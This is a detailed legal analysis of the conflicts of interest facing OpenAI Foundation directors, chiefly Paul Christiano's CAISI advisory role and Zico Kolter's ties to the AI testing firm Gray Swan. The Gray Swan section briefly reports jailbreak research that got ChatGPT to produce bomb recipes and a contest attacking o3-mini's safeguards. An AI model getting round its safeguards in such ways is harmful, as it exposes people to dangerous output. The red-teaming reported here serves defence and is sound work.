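His relationship with OpenAI Group PBC is less clear, and the company, rather than the Foundation, is usually the party whose model CAISI tests. He is only an observer at the company. The rules treat a corporation and the subsidiaries it controls as one "person", and assume control if the parent owns at least half of the subsidiary's voting securities. The Foundation owns far less than half of the ordinary equity, but it holds the special shares that appoint the directors. How to count those shares is debatable, but the answer probably doesn't matter, because ownership may not be the only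 way to show control. The rule also tells employees to use the same process when any other circumstance would raise doubts about their impartiality, and sitting on the board of a company's controlling nonprofit is surely such a circumstance.

The impartiality rule is weaker than section 208 in other respects. It applies only to matters with specific parties, so it doesn't cover an industry-wide standard. It is also not a criminal law, and an agency official can authorise the employee to take part if the government's need for the employee outweighs the concern about appearances. If section 208 also applies, the employee needs a statutory exemption or waiver instead.

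Supervisors can also keep an employee away from work that neither rule forbids, simply because it would look bad. That may be partly why the recusal covers rivals' models.

### Speaking for OpenAI and carrying information

Section 208 and the impartiality rule restrict an adviser's work for the government. Sections 203 and 205, in the same criminal code as Section 208, also restrict an adviser's dealings with the government on someone else's behalf. The Code of Federal Regulations lists Sections 203 and 205 among the conflict of interest statutes that apply to employees generally.

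Under section 205, a federal employee may not act, paid or unpaid, as someone's agent or attorney before a federal agency or court in a matter in which the United States is a party or has a direct and substantial interest. Section 203 bans accepting pay for such representation, including a share of the pay for representation by someone else.

This could easily come up if CAISI has questions about the safeguards on a new OpenAI model and the company wants somebody credible to answer them. The member of the Safety and Security Committee who used to run evaluations at the agency would be the obvious person to send, but sending him could be a crime. The published recusal covers only his advisory post, so it doesn't address this. He could still help colleagues at OpenAI prepare their answers, because these sections cover representation before the government, not internal work. He could also testify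 under oath.

The rules on government information also apply to Christiano's work as a director. Employees may not use non-public government information in financial transactions, or allow anyone to use it improperly "to further any private interest". A separate criminal law, the Trade Secrets Act, forbids federal employees to disclose companies' confidential business information without legal authority. If Christiano learned at CAISI that a rival's unreleased model could break into well-defended networks, he could not tell OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, even if he believed that doing so would make the company more careful.

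A subtler breach would be hard to detect. For example, he might urge the committee to delay a model because he knew from his government work that a competitor was months behind. Others would struggle to prove that he had used that information, and he might not be sure himself whether it had influenced him.

These rules protect the government's information and the information companies give it. Whether a director may share OpenAI's secrets with CAISI is a separate question that depends mainly on his duties to the Foundation and any confidentiality agreement he has signed.

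### Employee, special government employee or contractor

All of this depends on how the government employs him. Neither CAISI nor the Foundation has published his employment category, and the title "senior technical advisor" is not specific enough to show it.

| Type of appointment | Section 208 | Impartiality rule | Sections 203 and 205 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular employee, full-time or part-time | Applies | Applies | Apply to a wide range of federal matters |
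| Special government employee | Applies | Applies | Apply to fewer matters |
| Person on detail from an outside organisation under the federal personnel exchange law | Applies | Applies | Apply |
| Independent contractor | Does not apply | Does not apply | Do not apply |

A special government employee is someone an agency takes on for temporary duties, with or without pay, for at most 130 days in any 365-day period. Congress created the category so the government could use outside experts who have other jobs. Either this status or an ordinary part-time post would suit someone who also runs a research nonprofit and sits on a board.

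Section 208 expressly covers special government employees, who keep that status even on days when they do no government work. The main difference from regular employees is that they face narrower restrictions on representing others. Under sections 203 and 205, they may not represent others in specific-party matters that they have personally worked on for the government. Once they have served for more than 60 days in the past year, the ban extends to specific-party matters pending in their own department. Christiano's department is presumably Commerce, so if he were a special government employee who had passed the 60-day threshold, he would still be barred from speaking for OpenAI to CAISI about a test.

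Special government employees who sit on formal federal advisory committees get a further exemption. The Code of Federal Regulations gives the example of a chemist employed by a drug company that is developing an AIDS vaccine. She may help such a committee recommend standards for AIDS vaccine trials, because the standards would affect her employer only as one member of a class. An OpenAI director might want to do something similar for AI testing standards. But the exemption is for members of committees under the Federal Advisory Committee Act, and Christiano advises an agency's staff. It also covers only interests that arise from outside employment, and it isn't clear that an unpaid directorship would qualify.

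Christiano could also be on detail, meaning that an outside organisation has lent him to the agency. The current ethics standards treat people lent under the exchange law as employees. Patel described him in November as head of the Alignment Research Center, which makes a detail conceivable, although no one has reported one.

Section 208 applies to officers and employees, so it would not cover him if he were a genuine independent contractor. The agency would have to rely on his contract and federal procurement rules to control conflicts, and the Foundation's footnote might then be the most important publicly known restriction on him. In its announcement, the Foundation describes CAISI as the place "where he is a Senior Tech Advisor", which sounds more like employment, but a press announcement is poor evidence of a legal category.

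### Five matters under the law and the recusal

The law and the recusal differ in which matters they cover. The table assumes that Christiano is an employee of some kind, has no waiver, and would contribute substantially to each matter.

| Matter at CAISI | Section 208 | Impartiality rule | His recusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test of an OpenAI model | Probably keeps him out | Keeps him out unless an official authorises him | Keeps him out |
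| Test of a rival's model | Depends on what the result will decide | Usually leaves him free, with exceptions | Keeps him out |
| Testing standard for all frontier developers | Keeps him out if the standard has a real commercial effect | Does not apply | Unclear |
| General briefing on AI risk | Leaves him free | Does not apply | Leaves him free on a narrow reading |
| Inquiry into an OpenAI incident | Probably keeps him out | Keeps him out unless an official authorises him | Keeps him out |

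A test of an OpenAI model is a particular matter with a specific party, and running it or interpreting the results would be substantial participation. The financial effect is harder to establish. CAISI can't stop a release, so a defence lawyer could argue that a bad result affects the Foundation's shares only if customers, officials or investors later decide to act on it. That argument would fail if a federal agency were waiting for the result before buying the model. It might succeed for a routine research test, but then the impartiality rule would apply. The recusal makes it unnecessary to decide which rule applies.

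**A test of a rival's model** is harder to judge. In the closest example in the guidance, a Food and Drug Administration committee reviews an application for a lung cancer drug, and one member owns $20,000 of stock in the maker of the only similar drug. She may take part only because her shares fall under the $25,000 limit that then applied to companies that were affected without being parties. The example assumes that an owner has a financial interest in how the government treats a competitor, and no exemption like hers covers the Foundation's shares.

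Unlike drug approval, a CAISI test does not determine whether a product can go on the market. If a Google model did badly, Google might lose customers, and some of them might move to OpenAI, to Anthropic, or to no other company. In most cases, the effect on OpenAI looks too speculative for section 208 to apply. The answer changes if an agency is using the tests to choose between Google and OpenAI. In an example under the impartiality rule, a government employee is trying to buy a restaurant from a property developer who has also offered the government office space. The employee should not evaluate either the developer's offer or its competitor's, because the two are competing for the same lease. Christiano's promise to avoid all model evaluations therefore probably goes further than the law requires.

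The recusal may fall short of the law on **a testing standard for all frontier developers**. On the narrow reading, he could help write one. But only a handful of companies build frontier models, and they are at least as identifiable as the owners of meat-packing plants, so a standard that applies only to them is very likely a particular matter.

Whether the standard directly affects the Foundation's finances depends on what it does. NIST standards are often voluntary, and a guide that companies may ignore could have no predictable effect on anyone's shares. If the government made compliance a condition of federal contracts, or if the standard required months of testing before each release, the effect would be fairly easy to predict. It wouldn't matter that every competitor bore the same cost. An employee who followed only a narrow reading of the Foundation's sentence could then commit a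 crime without breaking his promise. Commerce Department lawyers have presumably noticed this, and may have given him stricter instructions than those in the footnote.

**A general briefing on AI risk** is the easiest case. The Office of Government Ethics gives the example of the president's economic advisers recommending growth policies, which is not a particular matter because it concerns the whole economy. The Foundation's shares would not make it unlawful for Christiano to explain to Commerce officials why he thinks advanced AI might escape human control.

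A briefing that starts on a broad subject can narrow to a particular matter. In another of the Office's examples, a proposal for broad health care reform is not a particular matter, but work on the section that limits prescription drug prices is, because it focuses on drug companies. Similarly, Christiano would be working on a particular matter if officials asked him what to do about the risk and he recommended a rule for the few companies that train the largest models. His November argument for a halt to work on training algorithms would be an example if he formally proposed it inside CAISI. Section 208 would apply even though the proposal would probably cost OpenAI money.

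**An inquiry into an OpenAI incident**, such as a federal examination of the attack on Hugging Face, involves a specific party and has obvious financial stakes if it could lead to penalties or lost contracts. Under both his recusal and the law, he should stay out of it on the government side. He may well be involved on OpenAI's side, because the company has said that its Safety and Security Committee will oversee the company's own investigation. Section 205 would then bar him from presenting the committee's findings to the government on OpenAI's behalf.

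### Waivers and the Sacks example

An agency can grant a waiver to an employee who has a financial conflict. For an ordinary waiver, under section 208(b)(1), the employee must fully disclose the interest to the official responsible for his appointment. Before he starts work, that official must decide in writing that the interest is not substantial enough to compromise his work for the government. The waiver should describe the interest, the matters it covers, the employee's role and any limits on it.

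The Code of Federal Regulations lists what the official may weigh, including the dollar value of the interest, whose interest it is, how much discretion the employee would have and how much the government needs him. The official may not rely on the employee's good character. This restriction is sensible, and it matters for Christiano because much of the public case for his dual role rests on his reputation for independence. An official could point out that he would not personally receive any of the Foundation's money, but would still have to explain why a stake worth well over $100 billion, in an organisation he has a legal duty to serve, was not substantial.

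Members of federal advisory committees can receive a different waiver, under section 208(b)(3), if the appointing official certifies that the need for their services outweighs the potential conflict of interest. The official may consider how hard it would be to find an equally qualified person without a conflict. That test would suit AI safety well, because so few people have the expertise. But like the exemption for advisory committee members, the waiver isn't available to someone who advises an agency's staff.

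The best-known recent waivers in AI policy are those for David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advised President Trump on AI and cryptocurrency as a special government employee. In 2025 the White House published two (b)(1) waivers for him, one for each subject. In each, it described his relevant investments and what he had sold or was selling, and concluded that his remaining interests were small enough, compared with his total wealth, for him to work on policy. Critics, including Senator Elizabeth Warren, objected that he was shaping policy for industries in which he and his firm were still invested.

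Critics object partly to the test itself. The regulations allow an official to compare a holding with the employee's total assets, so a very rich person can keep an interest that would disqualify someone of ordinary means. But anyone could read in the waivers which interests the White House had considered and why it thought them acceptable, so critics had specific reasoning to dispute. Nobody outside the government can examine Christiano's arrangement in this way.

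He may not have a waiver, and he would not need one for work he avoids. If the Commerce Department has given him one, for example so that he can advise on standards, it must send a copy to the Office of Government Ethics and release it on request, although it may withhold some information. Asking for a copy would therefore be an easy way to learn whether the department interprets his conflict more broadly than the footnote describes it.

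Under the Code of Federal Regulations, most employees can recuse themselves simply by not taking part in a matter, and need a written statement only if an ethics agreement or an official requires one. The rules describe a written record as "often prudent" and suggest that a senior official with a conflict might also notify subordinates so that they don't raise the subject with him. The lack of a published recusal document for Christiano is therefore consistent with full compliance, though notifying CAISI's evaluators would be an obvious precaution because he may know many of them.

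An employee who asks an ethics official for advice, discloses everything relevant and follows the advice in good faith can't be disciplined under the ethics standards. He can still be prosecuted under section 208, although the Justice Department may take his good faith into account. A breach of the standards doesn't give outsiders, such as a rival developer that suspects favouritism, a right to sue.

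CAISI could also decide that recusal is not enough. An agency may require an employee to give up an outside interest, including an unpaid directorship, if recusal would remove him from matters so central to his job that he could no longer do it properly, or if nobody else could readily take over the work. In the official example, the Bureau of Land Management promotes an employee to a policy post while she is the unpaid vice president of a wild horse charity that often comments on grazing rules. The Bureau may require her to resign from the charity instead of letting her recuse herself case by case.

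Christiano is recused from all model evaluations, which are CAISI's best-known work, so this rule fits his situation quite well. CAISI might reasonably answer that it has other evaluators and that his advice on other subjects is worth keeping. If it decided otherwise, he would normally have at most 90 days to leave the Foundation's board.

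## Charity law and conflicts inside the boardroom

The federal ethics statutes restrict what Christiano may do for the government. When he acts as a director of the OpenAI Foundation, charity law and corporate law apply instead. Lawmakers wrote most of these rules to stop insiders from enriching themselves at a charity's expense. The rules cover financial conflicts thoroughly, but a director's job at a public agency may not trigger them.

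### What a director owes the Foundation

American lawyers usually divide a charity director's obligations into care, loyalty and obedience.

The duty of care requires directors to prepare for meetings, ask questions and make informed decisions. Delaware courts usually find a breach only if a director was grossly negligent. Directors must also try in good faith to set up a system that brings serious problems to the board. Delaware courts treat a complete failure to try as disloyalty, which is more serious than carelessness. Such a system would need to alert the Safety and Security Committee to warning signs like those that preceded the attack on Hugging Face.

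The duty of loyalty requires a director to put the charity's interests ahead of his own and ahead of those of anyone else he serves. Christiano has no known shares in OpenAI, so the second requirement matters more in his case. For example, he must not vote for a weaker safety plan because a stronger one would embarrass his colleagues at CAISI.

The duty of obedience requires directors to keep the charity to the purpose in its charter. Delaware courts don't always treat it as a separate duty, but the memorandum with the California Attorney General lists it first, requiring directors to act "in support and furtherance of the Mission" and then with loyalty and care. The Not For Private Gain coalition's *An Open Letter* used this idea to oppose OpenAI's original restructuring plan. It argued that removing the nonprofit's control would breach a special duty to the charity's beneficiaries and exceed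 the corporation's legal powers.

This duty makes Christiano's two roles easier to reconcile than they would be at an ordinary company. The Foundation's mission is to benefit all of humanity, and good government testing plausibly serves it. But CAISI works for the US government, whose national security interests may differ from humanity's. A director also owes the Foundation itself a duty of loyalty, which includes keeping its secrets. He can't set this duty aside whenever he thinks doing so would better serve the mission.

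Under the memorandum, the company's chief compliance officer and outside lawyers give annual training on these duties only to directors who sit on both boards. The training therefore doesn't cover Christiano, even though his second duty is the most unusual on the Foundation's board.

### Delaware's duties and California's supervision

The OpenAI Foundation is a Delaware corporation. American courts generally apply the law of the state of incorporation to a corporation's internal affairs, including its directors' duties, and the memorandum also refers to Delaware law on this point. California's authority comes from a charity supervision statute that gives its Attorney General primary responsibility for protecting charitable assets, including those that nonprofits from other states hold in California. OpenAI agreed in the memorandum that the Foundation holds charitable assets in California.

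Bonta could investigate how the Foundation's directors have handled its assets and take them to court, where a judge would probably assess most of their conduct by Delaware's standards. Jennings could also sue as Delaware's Attorney General.

Few people can sue a charity's directors for disloyalty. A charity has no shareholders, and members of the public generally can't sue, even though the charity exists for their benefit. Under the bylaws attached to OpenAI's *Initial Registration Form* (2017), the directors are the organization's only members. Aprill, Chan Loui and Horwitz (2024) examined the legal mechanisms that protect OpenAI's charitable purpose and pointed to a continuing need for oversight by the board itself. With so few outside enforcers, much depends on how directors handle each other's conflicts.

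### Rules against enriching insiders

Four legal rules and one voluntary model policy are the most relevant to the Foundation's boardroom.

| Rule | What triggers it | Would a post at CAISI trigger it? |
|---|---|---|
| California Corporations Code, section 5233 | A deal with the charity in which a director has a material financial interest | Not by itself |
| California Corporations Code, section 5227 | The charity's payments to directors, or their close relatives, for other work | No, because any pay comes from the government |
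| Delaware General Corporation Law, section 144 | A deal in which a director has a material interest, or a material relationship with someone who has one | Possibly |
| Federal tax on excess benefits | A payment or other benefit to an insider worth more than the charity receives in return | No |
| The tax authority's model conflict policy | A director's financial interest, including pay from a body that has an arrangement with the charity | Possibly, if CAISI pays him |

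The two California sections apply to nonprofits that incorporate under California law, so they probably don't bind the Foundation directly, but they are still a useful guide to what the state's Attorney General would consider fair. Under section 5233, a charity can defend a deal that benefits a director if it made the deal for its own benefit and on fair terms. A majority of the directors in office must also have approved the deal in good faith and with knowledge of the facts, without counting the interested director's vote. Before approving it, they must have reasonably concluded that the charity couldn't get better terms elsewhere. If the defence fails, a court can make the director give up his profits and compensate the charity.

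Under Section 5227, no more than 49% of directors may be people whom the charity has paid in the past year for work other than board service, or close relatives of such people. Pay from other employers does not count, so a board made up entirely of government officials would meet the requirement.

Section 144 of Delaware's corporation law covers nonprofits as well as ordinary companies. Until 2025, it mainly stopped courts from canceling a deal just because a director had a conflict, but they could still examine whether the deal was fair. Under a March 2025 amendment, a court can no longer block a deal or award damages because of a director's conflict if the directors without a conflict know the material facts and approve the deal in good faith and without gross negligence. If most of the board has a conflict, a committee of at least two disinterested directors must approve or recommend the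 deal. A deal that fails these tests can still survive if it is fair to the corporation.

Under the amendment, a director is not disinterested if he has a material interest in the deal or a material relationship with someone who does. A professional or employment tie can count as material if it would reasonably be expected to impair his objectivity. This comes closer to Christiano's situation than any other legal rule. But section 144 only protects decisions from lawsuits and doesn't require a director with a conflict to leave the room. Its drafters also had business corporations in mind, so it isn't clear how much it would protect a charity's board against an attorney general.

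Federal tax law forbids a charity to let insiders, including board members, take a share of its earnings. The Fletcher School notes that this distinguishes charities from private companies. OpenAI's 2015 certificate of incorporation contains the same ban. If a public charity overpays an insider, the insider owes a tax of 25% of the excess, and a further 200% if he doesn't correct the overpayment in time. Anyone who knowingly approved the payment as a director or manager may owe 10% of the excess, up to $20,000 per transaction. The IRS presumes the payment is reasonable if directors without a conflict approved it, compared it with similar payments elsewhere and recorded their reasons at the time.

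These rules apply if the Foundation is still a public charity, as the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) classified it in 2016. If it became a private foundation for tax purposes, stricter rules would ban most deals with insiders, even at a fair price. Many public charities call themselves foundations, so its name does not show which type it is.

### Disclose, leave the room, vote and record

The IRS does not require charities to have a conflict of interest policy, but it asks about one on Form 990, the annual return that charities file and the public can read. A charity must state whether it has a written policy, whether its directors disclose their interests every year, how it enforces the policy and whether the policy is available to the public. The IRS also publishes a model policy with its instructions for new charities.

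Suppose a charity wants to rent an office from a company that one of its directors partly owns. Under the model policy, the director first tells the board about his stake and answers questions, then leaves while the others decide whether he has a conflict. If they decide he does, he may come back to make the case for the office, but he must leave again before the board discusses it and votes. The chair can appoint someone else to look for alternatives. The remaining directors then vote on whether the lease is fair and in the charity's interest. The minutes record the director's name and stake, who was present, the alternatives and the votes.

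It matters that a conflicted director leaves the room, because other directors find it awkward to call a colleague's building overpriced in front of him, even if he has promised not to vote.

The main gap in this procedure is that only a *financial* interest triggers it. Under the model policy, an unpaid adviser to an agency investigating the charity would have nothing to disclose, although most people would see the conflict. The policy might cover Christiano by accident, because its definition includes pay from any body with which the charity has "a transaction or arrangement", and CAISI has had a testing agreement with OpenAI. If CAISI pays him, his salary could count as a financial interest, but only if OpenAI's agreement is treated as the Foundation's own.

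A charity can close the gap by writing a broader policy. The Charity Commission, which regulates charities in England and Wales, tells trustees to declare conflicts of loyalty as well as financial ones. American charities can do the same, and some do, but the IRS model policy doesn't prompt them to.

The general duty of loyalty still covers an unpaid adviser. If he voted to help his agency at the charity's expense, he would breach that duty whatever the disclosure policy covered. But such a breach is hard to prove afterwards, and the policy is supposed to prevent it.

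### OpenAI's own policy and bylaws

OpenAI announced in March 2024 that it was strengthening its conflict of interest policy, adopting new governance guidelines and creating a whistleblower hotline. The law firm WilmerHale had just finished reviewing the board's brief removal of Sam Altman in November 2023. OpenAI did not publish the conflict of interest policy. Tong and Tiwary (2024) noted that the board gave few details of the changes, and that Altman had invested in many other companies.

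In the same announcement, OpenAI introduced a new director, Sue Desmond-Hellmann, a former head of the Gates Foundation who then sat on the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. OpenAI listed the council among her credentials, as it later did with Christiano's work at CAISI, and did not mention a recusal. Her case was milder, since the council gives broad advice on science policy and doesn't test OpenAI's models.

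From its founding, OpenAI stated in its tax returns that anyone could review its governing documents, financial statements and conflict-of-interest rules. When a reporter asked for them in late 2023, OpenAI replied that its policy had changed and supplied only a narrow financial statement, according to WIRED's *OpenAI Quietly Scrapped a Promise to Disclose Key Documents to the Public* (2024). The refusal was probably legal, because federal law makes a charity's tax returns public but not its conflict policy.

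In May 2026 the House Oversight Committee (2026) also requested a briefing on the audit committee that reviews potential conflicts of interest among OpenAI's directors and officers, along with documents going back to 2015. The request arose from concerns that Altman might have used OpenAI to raise the value of other companies he holds a stake in. A conflicts policy that OpenAI has tightened in response to such concerns will presumably deal well with investments, but it may not cover a second duty that involves no money.

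An early version of OpenAI's bylaws, which took effect in January 2016, is public. OpenAI has presumably amended the bylaws since, because this version caps the board at seven directors and the Foundation now has about eleven. Its article on interested directors covers deals with a director or officer, with an organisation in which that person has a financial interest, and with an organisation that the person also serves "as a director or officer". An unpaid seat on another charity's board would therefore count, but Christiano's post would not, because a technical adviser is neither a director nor an officer of CAISI.

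The 2016 bylaws are also more lenient than the model policy. A director with a conflict may stay in the meeting, join the discussion and vote. The deal is still valid if it was fair, or if a majority of the disinterested directors knew the facts and approved it in good faith. The bylaws leave stricter rules to the unpublished conflict policy, which directors must follow.

It is also unclear who advises the Foundation's directors on doubtful cases. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to disclose whether the nonprofit's board has its own lawyer. A deputy general counsel of OpenAI's operating company signed the memorandum with California on the nonprofit's behalf. If that lawyer's office also advises directors on conflicts, Christiano would be asking the company's lawyers how to handle conflicts involving the agency that tests the company's models.

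### Three decisions

A release decision is the hardest of the three. If CAISI tested a new OpenAI model and reported that the model finds software flaws more easily than the company's own tests had suggested, the Safety and Security Committee would have to decide whether to halt the release. That decision involves no deal with a director or payment to one, so the self-dealing rules don't apply.

The duty of loyalty and the mission-only rule for safety decisions both apply. The rule excludes "any other interest", which, read literally, includes an agency's interest in seeing its advice followed. Christiano may therefore treat CAISI's report as evidence but may not consider how ignoring it would affect CAISI's reputation.

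Whether he should take part probably depends on his connection with the test. If he designed it before September, he would be judging his own work and should stay out of the decision. If he had nothing to do with it, he could disclose his post, explain how such tests usually work, leave while the others decide how far to trust this one, and return to vote on the release. That arrangement works if the report is one piece of evidence among many. If the whole decision depends on the report, he has little left to vote on, and the committee has to choose between using his expertise and reducing the conflict of interest.

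Renewing OpenAI's testing agreement with CAISI is an easier case, because the two organisations are on opposite sides of a negotiation. CAISI might want earlier access to models and more time to test them, while OpenAI might want limits on what CAISI can publish. Christiano may know how far CAISI would compromise, and OpenAI would benefit from finding out.

The company would presumably negotiate the agreement. He has no vote at the company, but he might see the draft as an observer or committee member. The interested-director article in the 2016 bylaws wouldn't apply, but Delaware's newer definition might well treat him as interested, since the other party is the agency he works for. He should decline the papers and leave the room whenever either board discusses the terms. The Foundation would lose little, because its other directors can judge the contract without him, and one of the independent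 evaluators that OpenAI works with could advise on the technical parts.

The usual rules fit a grant to a director's former organisation quite well. For example, the Foundation funds AI safety, so its staff might propose a $20 million grant to Christiano's Alignment Research Center.

If he had left the centre and would gain nothing from the grant, most of the rules would not apply, because he would have no financial interest and the 2016 bylaws cover only organisations that a director currently serves. The grant would appear on Form 990 in the ordinary list of recipients, probably without mentioning his connection. If he still ran the centre, as Patel's description in November suggests, the bylaws would treat him as interested, and a grant that supported his salary could also give him a financial interest.

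He should step out in either case, since founders often care about an organisation long after they leave it. He could first answer factual questions about the centre's work. The other board members should then compare the proposal with similar ones and record why they chose it. The 2016 bylaws also let the board withdraw approval of a grant at any time. The field is so small that the Foundation could hardly fund it without facing such conflicts regularly.

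### Knowledge a director cannot share

A director's duty to keep government secrets can conflict with his duty to inform the board. Suppose that, before joining the Foundation's board, Christiano learned at CAISI that a simple trick defeated one type of safeguard on a rival's unreleased model. The Safety and Security Committee is about to vote on an OpenAI model that relies on the same type of safeguard.

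Under Delaware law, directors are generally expected to tell each other what they know about an important decision, but the Trade Secrets Act would bar Christiano from describing the rival's test. The Act, a criminal law, takes precedence because a director's duties can't oblige him to commit a crime. He would still have to decide how to handle the vote.

If he votes to halt the release and gives no reason, his colleagues can't test his judgement, and he may be misusing government information even without disclosing it. If he votes as though he had never seen the test, he may approve a release he believes is dangerous, which is hard to reconcile with acting in good faith.

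Abstaining is the safest choice legally, but it can reveal that he has secret information. If he takes part in nine votes and leaves before the tenth, the others will wonder what he knows about the tenth model. He would reveal less by following a fixed rule, such as staying out of every decision about a type of safeguard that he had tested for the government. However, he would then miss more votes, including many in which he knew nothing secret.

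Ideally, CAISI itself would warn OpenAI, either with the rival's permission or without identifying the rival. But Christiano's recusal may bar him from suggesting this to CAISI's evaluators. He could take the question to a government ethics official, who could pass it on, but that might take longer than the committee has.

Conversely, he might learn at an OpenAI board meeting of a danger the government ought to know about. The 2016 bylaws let a director inspect the books only for purposes reasonably related to his position as a director, so he couldn't inspect them to collect evidence for CAISI. He could press the company to report the danger, ask the Foundation's board to authorise disclosure, or resign in protest.

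A single director normally has no authority to disclose the organisation's secrets, and he would be taking a serious legal risk if he told the government. One could argue that his duty to the mission would justify doing so anyway, and that argument gets stronger as the danger gets worse.

### When a small committee loses a member

The Safety and Security Committee had four members in September 2024, according to Fortune (2024), and Christiano makes five, if nobody else has joined or left since. Under the 2016 bylaws, a committee's quorum is a majority of its members, which would be three. If Christiano steps out, the committee can still meet with one other member absent, but not with two.

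A single recusal could also decide whether a model is released, because it would leave four committee members, who might split evenly on whether the model is safe. A tie would block the model if the committee has to approve each release, but would let it out if the committee has to act to stop a release. The contract setting out the approval right might show which rule applies, but it is unpublished.

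The 2016 bylaws count an interested director towards the quorum when the board or a committee votes on a deal covered by the interested-director article, but that article doesn't cover release decisions. Even for a covered deal, a director who has left the room, as good practice demands, might not count as present. The committee can't avoid the quorum problem by voting in writing, because that requires the consent of every member, including the one with the conflict. It would have to meet, though the bylaws allow meetings by telephone.

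The board can name alternates to replace a "disqualified" committee member, but the six Foundation directors outside the committee, including Altman, all sit on the company's board too. An alternate would therefore have a vote at the company, while the member being replaced would be one of the only two Foundation directors who don't. Desmond-Hellmann might be a good choice for a decision about biological risks, but none of the six is known as an AI safety researcher.

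Christiano has only one vote, but he would be hard to replace because, without him, Kolter would be the committee's only AI researcher. OpenAI called Kolter "an invaluable technical director" when he joined in 2024. D'Angelo has experience running a technology company, Nakasone in military cyber operations and Seligman in corporate law.

The committee could hire outside experts, and the 2016 bylaws protect directors who rely in good faith on specialists chosen with reasonable care. Christiano could also teach the other members how to read a model evaluation before any particular model comes up, which would keep his conflict out of the decision. Neither option would fully replace a director who can question the company's researchers during the meeting and notice when an answer is incomplete. Kolter's outside posts could also give him a conflict, and if he and Christiano both had to step out,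 the committee would have no AI researcher left.

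## Commercial and research ties of the safety committee's members

Zico Kolter, who chairs the Safety and Security Committee, may have conflicts of interest because he co-founded Gray Swan, a company that tests and protects AI models. He has no publicly known government job.

Kolter joined Carnegie Mellon University in 2012 and became head of its machine learning department in June 2024, according to The Bradford Era (2024). When he joined OpenAI's board two months later, OpenAI listed his other posts as chief expert at Bosch, the German engineering company, and chief technical advisor at Gray Swan. Datadog's conference speaker biography, *Zico Kolter*, says he also co-founded Gray Swan, which OpenAI did not mention. The omission matters because a co-founder usually owns shares, while an adviser may only earn a fee.

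### Kolter and Gray Swan

Gray Swan grew out of research on breaking AI safeguards. In 2023 Kolter and his colleagues wrote a program that searches for strings of text that make a chatbot answer a forbidden request when added to it. The Bradford Era reported that he and the team behind Gray Swan got ChatGPT to produce insults and bomb recipes. This work qualifies him well to oversee OpenAI's safeguards. He told the newspaper, "You can't rely on companies to do all their own auditing". The advice is sound, but companies that follow it have to hire an outside tester, and Gray Swan is one of the firms they might hire.

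Gray Swan has tested models from both OpenAI and its rival Anthropic. In January 2025, when Kolter was already on the board, OpenAI tested its o3-mini model in a contest on Gray Swan's platform in which people tried to get around the model's safeguards. Later that year, Anthropic published results for Claude Opus 4.5 from a security test that Gray Swan had developed and run. Neither developer seems to have said what it paid Gray Swan, if anything. Kolter's shareholding in Gray Swan and his pay from it don't appear to be public either, and OpenAI has announced no recusal for him.

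A commercial relationship with OpenAI could sway him in either direction. If the committee told OpenAI to let outsiders attack a model for another month before release, Gray Swan might get the work. If OpenAI were already a big customer, he might hesitate to delay one of its products. Gray Swan may also learn about weaknesses in competitors' unreleased models, which he would have to keep from the committee, much as Christiano has to keep CAISI's secrets. A contract that supplied a third of Gray Swan's income might influence him, though a small one would hardly sway a well-known professor.

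Another Gray Swan co-founder, Dan Hendrycks, who heads the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, gave up his stake in the company in 2024, after critics said it could profit from a California AI bill that his centre supported. Kolter could do the same, although that is a lot to ask for a part-time board seat.

A cardiology rule would restrict him less. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026), a harsh critique of conflict rules in AI testing, cites two American heart associations' policy for the panels that write their treatment guidelines. Under that policy, a panel member has a relevant tie if he is connected to a company whose drug or device competes with one in the guideline. A member with such a tie may join the discussion but can't vote on the recommendations it affects.

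Under a similar rule, Kolter could explain to the committee how an attack works but couldn't vote on whether OpenAI must buy a type of protection that Gray Swan sells. The committee would lose little, because he could still vote on most releases.

His other two posts look less troublesome. The university job would matter more if OpenAI or a competitor funded his laboratory. Bosch may well use OpenAI's products, but a single release decision would barely affect a company of that size.

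### Christiano, his old employer and METR

Former employees of AI companies often keep shares, which can become very valuable if the company does well. Christiano, who left OpenAI in 2021, has said he holds no equity in it.

This rules out the most obvious financial conflict. His statement doesn't show whether he once held shares and sold them, but a past sale would give him no stake in OpenAI's future. Investments in competitors would be more relevant, and he doesn't seem to have said whether he has any. The OpenAI Foundation's announcement doesn't mention whether he is paid as a director. He also signed OpenAI's standard exit agreement when he left, which raises questions about his freedom to criticise the company rather than about money.

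Christiano has a less obvious connection to METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do and investigates how they might escape control. METR began as the evaluations team of the Alignment Research Center, which Christiano founded, before becoming a separate organisation. The centre's old web address for evaluations still leads to METR's site.

METR has examined OpenAI's work many times. METR's *Featured Research* lists evaluations of GPT-5, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and GPT-5.6 Sol, as well as the August 2026 investigation of the Hugging Face attack. METR also discloses there that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have given it free access to models and tokens.

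Christiano has no known financial interest in METR, which is a nonprofit and has no shares. The concern is that he might trust its findings more than those of an evaluator he doesn't know. He could also trust them less, since he may know the weaknesses of its methods better than anyone else on the committee. This is a mild conflict, and telling the other members about it is probably enough. The Foundation's announcement mentions the Alignment Research Center but not METR, so a reader who doesn't know the history wouldn't connect him to METR.

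METR's dependence on OpenAI is probably the bigger problem. METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol (2026) opens with a note that METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement and that OpenAI's communications and legal team required review and approval of the text. A good committee member would ask OpenAI to loosen such terms. But a request from Christiano would also benefit an organisation that grew out of his own, so it would be more convincing coming from Seligman or Nakasone.

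### The other three members

As far as the public record shows, the committee's other members are still Adam D'Angelo, Paul Nakasone and Nicole Seligman.

D'Angelo co-founded Quora, which launched Poe, an app that lets subscribers chat with models from OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers. That makes Quora a customer of OpenAI and, to some extent, a competitor of ChatGPT. If the committee delays a model, Poe has to wait for it, and D'Angelo would learn about the delay long before other customers. He probably has the most direct customer tie on the committee, yet it has attracted much less attention than Christiano's government post.

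Nakasone led the National Security Agency until 2024. The agency now runs the voluntary testing programme that the June 2026 executive order created, so he may have to judge his former subordinates' results. Seligman, a lawyer and former Sony executive, has no obvious tie of this kind.

### Terms for the embedded assessors

These ties have mattered more since 16 November 2026, when OpenAI announced that METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce would work with its internal systems as embedded assessors. The committee will presumably receive their reports, and its members will then have to judge work by organisations that some of them know well.

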